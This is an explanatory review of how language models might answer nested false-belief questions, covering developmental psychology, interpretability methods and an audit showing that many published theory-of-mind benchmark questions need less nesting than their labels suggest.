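# Higher-order theory of mind in language models: one shared belief representation or recursive circuits?

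## What is a higher-order belief question, and how can one look inside a model that answers it?

Theory of mind is the ability to understand people in terms of mental states such as desires, emotions and beliefs, and to recognize that these can differ from one's own. The term became prominent with a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. According to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, primatologists answered no and set the question aside for a time, while child psychologists began to ask when children develop one.

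Higher-order theory of mind concerns beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks. Large language models answer some such questions correctly, but a right answer doesn't show how the network reached it. The network might use a single representation of who believes what for every question. It might work through the names in turn, with each step using the result of the one before. It might also have separate machinery for each level of nesting, or rely on cues that let it answer without tracking nested beliefs. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need questions whose answers depend on every level of nesting, and methods for observing and altering the computation inside the network.

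### Beliefs about beliefs

The standard test for children is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells its best-known story. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, and a child who gives it has distinguished Maxi's belief from the facts. Maxi's belief has to be false because, if the chocolate were still in the cupboard, a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by naming where it was.

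In the original experiment, no three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract that PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces. Forgetting explains little of this, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases. Wellman and colleagues later pooled 178 studies and found that, across countries, children's scores rise from below chance to above chance as they get older. The youngest children score below chance because they tend to name the object's real location rather than guess.

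In 1985 Perner and Wimmer extended false belief tasks to second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* (Fadda, Parisi and colleagues, 2016) describes a second-order task in which two characters see an ice-cream van in the park. Someone then tells each of them separately that the van has moved to the church, and neither learns that the other has heard. The test question is where the first character thinks the second will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park. Children pass such tasks one to three years after they pass first-order ones, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017).

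In the van story, a child who wrongly answers "the church" may have ignored both characters and named the van's real location, or may have worked out correctly where the second character will go and ignored the first. Arslan and colleagues used a design that separates the two errors. Murat puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Ayla moves it to a toy box, and Murat sees her through the window without her noticing. Later, when both are gone, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. A child who follows the whole nesting says "drawer", one who gives Murat's own belief says "toy box", and one who gives the real location says "TV stand". The 72 children tested, aged five and six, answered correctly 17% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 65% were Murat's own belief and 29% were the real location. Earlier studies had disagreed on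 which error is more common, so these proportions may not be stable, but the extra move shows which error a child made, and the same design works on language models.

### The cake story

One more character and one more misunderstanding give a third level:

1. Ann, Ben and Carl see a cake go into a tin. Carl leaves in front of both the others.
2. Ann moves the cake to a box while Ben watches. Carl looks on through the window. Ann and Ben each notice him, and each supposes that the other has not. Carl goes home.
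3. Ben leaves. Ann moves the cake to a drawer, and Ben watches unseen.
4. Ann leaves. Dan moves the cake to a shelf, and none of the three sees it.

| Question | Order | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the cake? | 0 | shelf | Dan moved it last |
| Where does Ann think it is? | 1 | drawer | She put it there and missed Dan's move |
| Where does Ben think it is? | 1 | drawer | He watched Ann unseen and missed Dan's move |
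| Where does Carl think it is? | 1 | box | He saw the second event and went home |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is? | 2 | box | Ann supposes that Ben missed the move to the drawer |
| Where does Ann think Carl thinks it is? | 2 | box | Ann noticed Carl at the window |
| Where does Ben think Carl thinks it is? | 2 | box | Ben noticed him too |
| Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks it is? | 3 | tin | Ann supposes that Ben did not notice Carl |

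In the last row, Ann knows that Carl saw the cake go into the box, but she thinks Ben didn't notice Carl at the window. As far as she can tell, Ben last saw Carl walking out while the cake was still in the tin. She therefore concludes that Ben thinks Carl believes the cake is in the tin. Ben did notice Carl at the window, and Ann's mistake about this is the only reason the answer is "tin" here and "box" in the row above.

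The order of a question is the number of nested beliefs in it. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a set of test stories for language models, uses this numbering, from a zeroth-order question about where an object really is to a fourth-order one with four characters. A question about where someone will look has the same order as one about where he thinks the object is. Some researchers also count the respondent as a level, so their "level two" can be a first-order question.

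The belief chain of a nested question lists its characters from the outermost to the innermost, here Ann, Ben, Carl. Removing characters from the inner end leaves a prefix, either Ann alone or Ann and Ben. In the cake story, the answer is drawer for Ann alone, box for Ann and Ben, and tin for the full chain, and each answer comes from a different event. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of such events the effective order of the question. It is three here, but in published tests it is often lower than the question's order.

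No shorter chain of these names gives "tin", and the cake is not really in the tin. A respondent who skips a character will therefore answer wrongly, and the wrong answer gives some indication of what they skipped, although "box" could result from several different omissions. However, the tin is also the first place in the story, so a respondent who always names the first place would be right without considering Carl. You and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own questions, in which the innermost belief tends to depend on one of the earliest events. A proper test set would have to vary whether the first place is the correct answer, for instance by starting some versions with the cake on a plate.

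### What happens inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that recurs in this research, has 28 layers.

Each layer takes the current vector at every token as input and adds something to it. The running total at a token is the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, components that bring in information from other tokens. At the word "Carl" in the question, for example, a head might give most of its weight to the sentence about the window and copy information from it. The rest comes from a component that works on each token separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at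 the last token into a score for every possible next token, and a high score for "tin" makes "tin" the likely answer. One run from input to scores is a forward pass.

In these models, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. If the story comes before the question, the vectors at the story's tokens are therefore the same whichever question follows. They may already contain information about what Carl saw, but they cannot depend on whether the question is about Carl.

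The other feature is that a layer's output reaches only later layers within the same forward pass. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's result. If a model first finds Ann's view of Ben and then uses it to find Ann's view of Ben's view of Carl, the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first. The number of layers therefore limits how many such steps fit into one pass. Written reasoning loosens this limit because each token the model writes becomes new input and passes through every layer, starting from the first. In the two models whose internals they studied, You and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode, so neither model had written steps to draw on.

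### Four tools

Looking inside a model requires its weights, the learned numbers that determine its computation, so this work is limited to models whose developers publish them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, intervened on open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters but could test commercial ones such as GPT-4o only by their answers.

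**Linear probes** test whether a simple formula can recover a fact from a network's activations, its internal numbers. A researcher might write a thousand variants of the cake story, with Carl looking through the window in half of them and walking straight home in the other half. The researcher runs the model on each variant, saves the activation vector *h* at the last token after, say, layer 15, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive when Carl believes "box" and negative when he believes "tin". The model does not change. If the formula sorts new stories much better than the 50% expected by chance, Carl's belief is decodable at that layer.

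In 2024, Zhu and colleagues probed the attention heads of two models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using false-belief stories. The probes recovered the protagonist's belief and the true state of the world separately, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes the same pair of probes in multimodal models, which take other inputs besides text. The protagonist's belief could be recovered from many heads in those models too. These results concern only what one character believes about the world, with no nested beliefs.

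**Activation patching** replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. For example, we can run the model on the cake story twice, once with the question "Where does Ann think the cake is?" and once with "Carl" in place of "Ann". The answers should be "drawer" and "box". We then repeat the Ann run, but overwrite the vector at "Ann" after some layer with the vector at "Carl" from the other run. After the first layer, this does little more than change the name, so the answer should become "box". Much later in the stack, the same replacement may do nothing, while overwriting the vector at the last token changes the answer to "box". In that case, the information about whose belief is in question must have moved from the name to the last token somewhere in between. You and colleagues patched every question token at every layer in this way in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, using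 pairs of third-order questions that differed in one character's name. Because patching swaps a whole vector, which holds many things at once, it shows where something important is but not what it is.

**Blocking attention** to a passage tests whether an answer depends on that part of the story. You et al. stop the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph and measure how far the log-probability of the model's original answer falls, in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7, so an answer that had a 60% chance drops to 22%. They treat a fall of more than one nat as critical, which is a cautious threshold because blocking random paragraphs lowered the log-probability by only 0.06 nats in Gemma and 0.02 in Qwen3. If a model relies on the first event to answer "tin" in the cake story, blocking the first paragraph should make that answer much less likely.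 A small fall is harder to interpret, because later paragraphs can still attend to the blocked one and may pass its content to the question.

**Interchange subspaces** narrow a patch from the whole vector to a few directions in it. In an example from Steele and colleagues, Anna believes that a cup is blue in one text and red in another, and the model answers accordingly. When they copy only one small component of the internal state from the red run into the blue run at the moment of answering, the answer changes to red. If *h* is the vector in the blue run, *d* the donor vector from the red run and *P* the projection onto the chosen directions, the new vector is *h + P(d − h)*. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds the directions by keeping the model fixed and adjusting *P* until the swap changes the answer to the donor's value as reliably as possible.

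In one set of these experiments, the subspace had eight dimensions. Steele and colleagues test it on items that the search did not use and compare it with a random subspace of the same kind. They can also find directions with one type of question and apply the swap to another, which directly tests whether the two types depend on the same part of the state. When the two types are questions of different orders, this tests cross-order transfer. The search selects whatever directions change the answer, so it can find ones that the model does not rely on in an ordinary run. One check is to delete the component from an ordinary run, without a donor, and see whether the model still answers correctly.

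### Why decodable does not mean used

A researcher builds a probe outside the network by choosing a fact, supplying labels and fitting the weights. This procedure doesn't require later layers to use the direction the probe finds. The residual stream carries much information that plays no part in a particular answer, including leftovers from earlier steps and facts that only correlate with the one of interest.

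Probe accuracy does not reliably show whether a model uses the information being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes recover the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, yet patching those tokens no longer affects the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flips the prediction although probes find little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language-model probe for true and false statements into smaller features and disables them in turn. Alignment with the probe was a poor guide to which features affected behaviour. Selecting features based on their activation as well as their alignment changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as using alignment alone. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a model can hold the right information and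 still answer wrongly. It compares a probe with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same forward pass, on questions about which of two things causes the other.

Steele and colleagues found that a probe on the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could identify perfectly, from layer 1 to layer 28, whether the colour came from a clause about Anna's belief or one about reality. Yet the subspace at that word which controls the answer barely distinguished the two, and swapping it changed answers about reality about as much as answers about belief. The stories were short texts about cups and colours, and this probe was run on only one model, but a probe could also recover information about nested beliefs that the model doesn't use. Suppose a probe recovers "box", Ann's view of Ben's belief, while a model is answering the question about Ann, Ben and Carl. The model may have needed that intermediate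 result to reach "tin", or it may have computed it without using it. Only intervening on the result can show which is true.

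## What are the competing accounts?

A model that answers "tin" in the cake story may or may not have worked out "drawer" and "box" first. At least five accounts, and a hybrid, could explain how it reaches the answer. Each is a procedure that a reader can carry out by hand on the same question: where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks the cake is?

### One record for questions of every order

The simplest shared representation is a flat table of who saw what.

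| Event | Place | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tin | Ann, Ben, Carl |
| 2 | box | Ann, Ben, Carl |
| 3 | drawer | Ann, Ben |
| 4 | shelf | Dan |

To answer a nested question, the model picks the latest event that everyone in the belief chain saw. For Ann, Ben and Carl that is event 2, so the model wrongly answers "box". The table gives the right answer to all three first-order questions but fails at second order. Ann thinks that Ben missed event 3 and that he believes the cake is in the box, but the table gives "drawer" because both of them saw event 3. The table also ignores the order of the names, so it gives the same answer for what Ben thinks Ann thinks, where "drawer" is correct.

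A flat table is still a serious candidate, because it works whenever the people who see an event also see each other seeing it. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HI-TOM, for example, anyone in a room sees what happens there, and every character learns of every arrival and departure. A flat table should do well on such stories, leaving aside what the characters tell one another. The paper also describes TimeToM, a prompting method that does something close to this. It lists the moments each character had access to, keeps those that all the named characters share, and then treats the nested question as a first-order one.

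A richer record also includes who knows what each person saw. For event 3, it shows that Ben knows Ann moved the cake but Ann doesn't know Ben watched. For event 2, it shows that Ann and Ben both noticed Carl, but Ann thinks Ben didn't. The search again runs backwards from the latest event. It rules out event 3 when it reaches Ben and event 2 when it reaches Carl. That leaves event 1, which all three watched openly, so the answer is "tin".

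You et al. built HopTrace, a working system based on this account. A language model reads a story once and writes records of this kind, and an ordinary program then uses them to answer every question. The program runs a new search of the records for each prefix, but only the search for the full chain determines the answer. The searches for shorter prefixes return "drawer" and "box", which the program does not use to reach "tin".

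When You and colleagues removed the extra detail by flattening the records, average accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points across four commercial models and 900 questions about 100 short written stories. Given correct records, the program correctly answered every question in a smaller set of 90. These results show what information such questions require, but they show little about where a network stores it, because the program looked it up outside the model.

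A network could also store the answer to every possible chain while it reads the story. With *n* characters, there are *n(n − 1)^(k − 1)* chains at order *k*, because any character can come first and each later place can go to anyone except the character just before. This count leaves out immediate repetitions because what Ann thinks Ann thinks is what Ann thinks. Three characters make 12 chains at order three, and five characters make 320 at order four. If the question comes after the story, the network would have to prepare all 320 answers for every object in the story to have the one it needs.

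A compact record needs far fewer entries. In You and colleagues' notation, a group of people who openly watched an event together covers every chain made up of their names, however long, so event 1 needs only one entry. But their program then has more work to do when it answers a question. It has to follow the chain from name to name, checking that each person belongs to the same group as the one before or to a group which that group observed. This step is hard for some language models. When the models had to apply the rules themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed close to the full system's accuracy, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 29.2%. A network might therefore have a shared representation and still need something like a recursive circuit to read it.

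### Working through the names

On the recursive account, the network answers the question in steps, and each step starts from the result of the last. It begins with all four events and filters them:

1. Ann saw events 1, 2 and 3. The latest is the drawer.
2. Of those, Ann thinks Ben saw 1 and 2. The latest is the box.
3. Of those, Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl saw only 1, the tin.

The network has to carry a whole version of the story from one step to the next, including who noticed whom. A list of event numbers is not quite enough, because the third step must use event 2 as Ann imagines Ben saw it, without Carl at the window.

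Lei and colleagues built a prompting method, RecToM, on this principle. It turns the story into a sequence of states and events, then constructs the first character's version of that sequence. When the character can't see what is happening, the method keeps the last state they knew unless something they do observe changes it. It builds the second character's version from the first character's version, not from the original story, and so on for each further character. The nested question then becomes an ordinary question about where the object is in the final version. On HI-TOM the method reached 100% accuracy with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. On the questions from You and colleagues, which were designed to keep the levels distinct, it averaged 54.9% across four models. A recursive procedure depends on correctly judging who noticed what at each step, and those stories make that harder.

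A lookup can resemble recursion but give the wrong answer. For example, it could take the last event Ann saw, then the last event up to that point that Ben saw, then the last event up to that point that Carl saw. In the cake story, this gives events 3, 3 and 2, so the answer is "box". Each step uses a person's own belief when it should use the previous person's view of that belief. Putting this kind of lookup into HopTrace lowered its score by 39.9 points, more than flattening the records did.

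Recursion can also start with the innermost character. Arslan and colleagues wrote a computer model of children's reasoning that first works out what that character saw and then checks whether the outer character knows it. Extended to the cake story, the model would start with Carl, who last saw the cake go into the box. Ben noticed Carl at the window, so the answer stays "box". Ann supposes that Ben didn't notice, so the model goes back to "tin". The final answer is the same as when recursion starts with Ann, but the intermediate results differ. A network that starts with Ann and stops too early will output "drawer" or "box", whereas one that starts with Carl and stops too early can only output "box". Researchers who look for intermediate results but assume the wrong direction could miss a recursive circuit altogether.

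### Why one pass cannot reuse a head

In programming, a recursive function calls itself. A standard transformer can't do this within a single forward pass, because a layer's output reaches only later layers. If a head in layer 10 finds what Ann saw, it can't use that result itself, even at a later token, because it reads the earlier tokens as they were on entering layer 10, before it added anything to them. To then work out what Ann thinks Ben saw, the network needs another head in a later layer that has learned much the same operation, and a third step needs a third head in a still later layer.

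A recursive circuit in a transformer is therefore a series of copies of the same step, and the later copies can appear specific to one order. The third copy is needed only when a question names at least three characters, so disabling it would impair third-order answers but not first-order ones, as would disabling a dedicated third-order circuit. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers have to disable the earlier steps. If a recursive circuit begins with the outermost name, disabling the first step should impair answers of every order, and disabling the second should impair both second- and third-order answers. If each order had a separate circuit, second-order answers could be impaired without affecting third-order ones.

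The copies also have their own weights, so training may lead them to do the same job but write their results in different directions. A subspace that works for one step may then not work for the next, and poor transfer between orders would be weaker evidence against recursion than it first appears.

Written reasoning avoids this constraint, and RecToM takes advantage of that by using an external procedure to call the model repeatedly. In You and colleagues' tests, it made about 32 calls per story to answer five questions. Its success would not show that a model can perform the same steps in one pass without writing them out. Experiments are needed to find out how many steps the layers can perform.

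### Separate circuits, shortcuts and a hybrid

In another account, the network detects how many beliefs the question nests and routes the question to a circuit for that order. In the cake story, the third-order circuit takes Ann, Ben, Carl and the events, and produces "tin" without help from whatever answers questions about Ann alone. This account specifies which parts the network needs for which questions but leaves their inner workings open, so a third-order circuit might even use its own table. The main weakness is that the network has to relearn at each order much of what it already does at the order below, and it has no obvious way to answer questions of an order missing from its training.

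A shortcut reaches an answer by skipping at least one level of the nesting. In the cake story, naming the first place happens to give the right answer, but naming the cake's real location or answering for Ann or Carl alone does not. A different shortcut might work in another story. The flat table is a borderline case because it includes every name but omits what each person thinks about the next. A model may also combine shortcuts with real tracking, for example by following two characters correctly and ignoring the rest.

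The hybrid account comes from Steele and colleagues, whose experiments on cups and colours separate two parts of the computation. The value slot is the subspace that holds an attributed value, such as the colour someone thinks a cup is. The router is the subspace at the question that selects whose version of the facts the model reads out. In this account, questions of every order share one slot, but each order has its own router. "Drawer", "box" and "tin" would all pass through the same slot, and a third-order router would select "tin". So far the evidence covers only first- and second-order questions, and the evidence for the slot comes from a different model than the evidence for the router.

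Steele and colleagues describe nested belief in these models as "a flat re-application of one-level machinery". They contrast it with a 2023 method by Melanie Sclar and colleagues that keeps explicit graphs of nested beliefs outside the model. The hybrid explains how a value is held and selected, but not how the network works out that Ann thinks Ben missed Carl at the window. The network could use a rich record or a recursive circuit to do this before the value reaches the slot, so evidence for the hybrid would not rule out either.

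### The same dispute about children

Since the 1980s, developmental psychologists have debated a related question: why children pass second-order tasks later than first-order ones. In 1988 Josef Perner argued that children must first discover that mental states can be embedded in one another. In *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism*, Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (1994) argued that children already have the necessary concept but lack the capacity to apply it to a longer problem.

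Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan used a shorter task that they had developed with Deborah Zaitchik, on which almost half of a group of preschoolers could answer a second-order question and justify the answer. In one story, Peter's mother has bought him a puppy but tells him she got him a toy. Peter finds the puppy without her knowing. His grandmother then asks his mother what Peter thinks he is getting, and the child being tested has to say what his mother replies. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan gave two such stories to 12 autistic participants and 12 with intellectual disabilities, all of whom had passed a first-order task. Seven of the autistic participants and eight of those with intellectual disabilities answered the false-belief question correctly in both stories. In an earlier study by Simon Baron-Cohen that used the longer ice-cream van story, none of ten autistic participants who had passed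 a first-order task succeeded. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan concluded that, after first-order understanding, progress depends more on processing capacity than on new concepts.

Their results are good evidence that the demands of the task matter, but weaker evidence that no new concept is involved. The new task was easier in several ways. Just before the final question, the experimenter reminded the child that the mother didn't know what Peter had seen, which is the fact the nested belief depends on. The right answer, a toy, was also what the mother had told Peter earlier, so a child could succeed by repeating her lie. When participants explained their correct answers, none spelled out a belief about a belief, and the most common good explanation was the deception. The groups were also small.

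Later work has not settled the matter. Scott Miller's review, *Children's understanding of second-order mental states* (2009), finds that children succeed at about age five or six, depending somewhat on the method. Performance correlates with both language and executive function, the ability to control one's attention and actions, but the review finds that the causes of these correlations remain unknown. The correlations fit either view, since a child might need language to acquire the concept or to follow the story. Results also still depend on the story. In *Desires and beliefs*, a more recent study, children scored below chance on the ice-cream van story, but the older children did not score below chance on a story about a chocolate bar.

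Arslan and colleagues reject both pure positions. They argue that a child must first realize that first-order reasoning can apply to itself, then have the skill to carry it out, and then gain enough experience to know when to use it. They built two versions of their model in ACT-R, a computer framework for simulating human memory and decisions. One version begins by naming the object's real location and stores a strategy one order higher each time it receives the feedback "Wrong". It gave first-order answers for a long phase before reaching stable second-order answers after about 50 repetitions. The other version starts with all three strategies and lowers the rating of any that fails. It switched between real locations and first-order answers, with no clear preference.

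The children's errors were mostly first-order answers, as the first version predicts. But that version predicts no real-location errors, and some children made them. Arslan and colleagues attribute these errors to distraction or to limits on working memory, since a child has to hold the inner answer in mind while working on the outer belief. In this model, then, the first step up requires an insight, and after that the same procedure runs with one more level to hold in memory.

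Wang and Wang (2025) extend the dispute to language models in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*. They trained small transformers, mainly one with 0.37 billion parameters, on artificial stories with only first-order questions. In six sets of stories with three containers, accuracy fell by 15 to 42 percentage points from first to second order, and by another 2 to 12 points from second to third. Wang and Wang interpret the first drop as a qualitative step and the second as added complexity. But because the networks had never seen second-order questions in training, a large first drop would be unsurprising whether or not second-order belief needs anything conceptually new.

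The debate about children matches the debate about language models only in part. If children need one new concept, their performance should break between first and second order, but not again at third. Separate circuits in a network could produce a break at every order. The view that children are limited by capacity is closest to the recursive account, with a network's layers acting as its working memory. However, a rich record of beliefs also becomes harder to build and read as the chains grow longer.

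### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form. The predictions for the recursive circuit assume that the network starts with the outermost name. The errors column is the least useful for telling the accounts apart, because several of them predict "box".

| Account | Transfer between orders | Timing across layers | Selective damage | Typical errors in the cake story |
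|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flat table | High | Same layers for every order | All orders suffer together | "Box"; same answer when the names change places |
| Shared rich record | High | No fixed delay per name if answers are stored; later for longer chains if the record is compact | All orders suffer; losing one fact about who noticed whom spoils only the chains that need it | "Box", if the record omits Ann's mistake about Ben |
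| Recursive circuit | Partial; copies may use different directions | One later step for each name: drawer, box, tin | An early step affects every order, a late step only the higher ones | "Drawer" or "box", from stopping early |
| Separate circuits | Low | No necessary sequence | Any one order can fail alone, even second without third | No fixed pattern |
| Shortcuts | High where two orders share a cue | No later for higher orders | Removing evidence about an ignored character changes nothing | "Shelf", "drawer" or "box", depending on the cue |
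| Shared slot, router for each order | High for the slot, low for the routers | Depends on how the network works out the value | Slot: every order; router: one order | "Drawer" or "box", if a lower-order router takes over |

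## Do high scores on higher-order questions show nested reasoning?

A theory of how models nest beliefs is needed only if they do nest them. The first two tests provide little evidence about this, because most of their questions can be answered without nesting. Their results also conflicted. He and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 did worse on HI-TOM as the order of the questions rose. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that the same model matched adults overall and beat them at the highest order tested.

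### Two early tests

In HI-TOM's stories, five characters enter a room, may move an object, and leave one at a time. This happens for one to three rounds. In half of the stories, characters also make false claims about where the object is, publicly or in private. Each story has five questions, from order zero to order four, with 15 possible answers. GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, with about 58% correct overall. Its accuracy was almost perfect at order zero but a little above 20% at order four.

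He and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts an answer only if the model got every lower-order question about that story right too. This score fell from near perfect to near zero as the order rose, but it cannot rise with order because each order adds another question the model must get right. On the ordinary score, two of the other models, Claude-instant and Guanaco, each did about equally well at every order when they answered without explaining their reasoning.

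GPT-4's answers suggest that it often treated higher-order questions as if they were only about the innermost character's own belief. In HI-TOM, the first-order question is about the innermost character of the longer chains. GPT-4 repeated its first-order answer on 72.4% of second-order questions, 64.6% of third-order ones and 59.8% of fourth-order ones, but the correct answer matched the correct first-order answer in only 30.9%, 20.9% and 22.2% of cases. In the cake story, this habit would produce "box", Carl's own belief, whenever the question was about what others think Carl believes.

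Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel, and ten about plain facts. They tested five models and collected 29,259 answers from adults in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. On the mental-state statements, GPT-4 scored 89% and the adults 90%. On sixth-order statements, the highest order tested, GPT-4 scored 93% and the adults 82%.

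GPT-4's lead over the adults is not statistically significant. There were 14 statements at each level, each tested in four conditions, and GPT-4 got 52 out of 56 right while the adults got 46. At the fifth level, the adults did significantly better than GPT-4, with 98% against 82%. The adult scores are also majority votes, so a statement counted as correct if more than half of the people who saw it judged it correctly. The adults' 46 out of 56 is therefore not what a typical adult would score.

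The 2024 preprint concluded that the best models had "a generalised capacity for ToM". Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) kept the title for the journal version but dropped that claim from the abstract. They also say that they did not assess the mechanisms behind the answers, and that these could include statistical shortcuts.

### Counting events instead of names

Effective order, the measure that You and colleagues introduced in October 2026, makes it possible to check how much nesting a question requires. Take a question whose belief chain is *q₁, …, qₖ*. For each prefix of the chain, find the latest event that settles what the prefix's nested belief is. Call the event for the first *j* names *sⱼ*. The effective order is the number of different events on that list:

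*r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|*, which is at most *k*.

An event settles only the first character's belief if it changed what that character believes. It settles a longer prefix if the first character really had access to it, thinks the second did, thinks the second thinks the third did, and so on, even if the first character is wrong about the others. For example, if Ann wrongly thinks that Ben saw a move, that move still counts toward what Ann thinks Ben thinks.

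In the cake story, events 3, 2 and 1 settle the three prefixes in turn, so *r* = 3. This equals the number of names, so the question has full effective order.

If Ann, Ben and Carl instead stay in the room and openly watch every move, including Dan's, event 4 settles all three prefixes, so *r* = 1. The question is worded the same, but the answer for every prefix is now "shelf", which is where the cake actually is. A model that ignores all three names and just reports the cake's location will therefore answer correctly.

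Effective order (*r*) depends on both the question and the story, so two questions about the same story can have different effective orders. In the original story, "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the cake is?" has *r* = 2, while "Where does Ben think Ann thinks the cake is?" has *r* = 1. Ben's latest information comes from event 3, when he watched Ann move the cake, so that event determines both where he thinks it is and where he thinks she thinks it is.

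The measure counts events, not places, so it doesn't detect when two prefixes have the same answer. Suppose that in event 3 Ann puts the cake back in the tin instead of moving it to a drawer. The three prefixes still depend on three events, so *r* is still 3, but the answer for Ann alone is now "tin", the same as the answer to the full question, and a model that stops after the first name is right by coincidence. You et al. therefore check for matching answers separately.

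### What the published questions require

You and colleagues applied this measure to the hardest questions in three existing test sets. ToMi (2019) and ExploreToM (2025) include questions up to second order, and HI-TOM includes questions up to fourth. Programs generated the stories in all three, so the researchers could work out who saw what from the programs' records of each action, without relying on the published answers.

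| Test set | Questions audited | Order | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| HI-TOM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of HI-TOM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on four different events. One or two events are enough for 89 of the 120. The mean effective order rises only from 1.40 for second-order questions to 2.07 for fourth-order questions.

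Levels collapse in three ways, and small changes to the cake story can produce each of them:

- **Subsumed perspectives.** Ben stands beside Ann while she moves the cake to the drawer, and both know it. Adding Ben to the question adds no new event, because the one that settles Ann's belief also settles her view of his.
- **Idle gaps.** Ben leaves before Ann does, but nobody touches the cake in between. The two have seen different things, none of which concerns the cake.
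- **Reported mental states.** Ann remarks that Ben thinks Carl believes the cake is in the tin. One sentence settles several levels, and a reader only has to find it.

In HI-TOM, these account for 54%, 33% and 13% of the collapsed levels. In ExploreToM, idle gaps affect 2,881 of the 3,080 second-order questions that fall short.

A model can also answer correctly without nested reasoning when a simpler question has the same answer. In 85.0% of HI-TOM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's real location. No single shortcut would score 85%, since the matching prefix varies from question to question. Still, a model that tracks one or two characters and guesses among the resulting locations has a good chance of being right.

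He and colleagues added the false claims partly so that an object's first or last location would not give the answer away, and the claims did help. The mean effective order of fourth-order questions is 2.44 with claims and 1.84 without. But the claims can't make up for stories in which the characters mostly share the same information.

The audit also found conflicts in HI-TOM's answer key. Every question appears in two prompt formats, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions the released key gives a different correct answer in each format. A model that gives the same answer in both formats can therefore average at most 77% on fourth-order questions. There are no such conflicts at orders zero and one, so some of the measured decline comes from the answer key, though GPT-4's scores fell much further than the conflicts can explain. Lei and colleagues report that RecToM outperforms earlier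 methods on HI-TOM. RecToM does build one character's view from another's, but its score is weak evidence that this nesting works, because few of the questions would expose a mistake in the later steps.

The statements in Street et al. have fewer levels of nesting than their labels indicate. Street et al. count the respondent as a level, and You et al. note that the levels also include mental-state verbs that are side by side rather than nested. The table compares the published levels with the nesting that You et al. found.

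| Published level | Order | Mean effective order | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.07 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 3–4 | 1.50 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 3–4 | 2.00 | 93% | 82% |

The mean of 1.07 at the third published level implies that only one of its 14 statements has full effective order, and no statement above that level does. Of the 21 true statements that nest at least three mental states, ten describe a nested state that the story reports outright. This part of the audit is less reliable than the rest because the stories are handwritten and You et al. used a language model to decide which event supports each belief.

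GPT-4 scored lowest at the fourth level and then improved. The audit may also explain part of this pattern. The top three levels differ little in how much they nest, so there was little reason to expect a steady decline across them. The rise is still unexplained. Street and colleagues suggest that people may switch to a different cognitive process at the fifth level, and that GPT-4 may have picked up the pattern from human text. With 14 statements per level, the wording of a few could also be responsible.

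### People skip levels too

Psychologists had already found this problem in tests of people. Street and colleagues modelled their stories on the Imposing Memory Task, which had led researchers to believe that most adults can follow about five levels of nesting. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, took a nine-level statement from one version of that test and shortened it at every possible point from each end. Of the 16 shortened statements, 14 had the same answer as the full one, "false", so a participant who stopped following after two or three names would usually have answered correctly.

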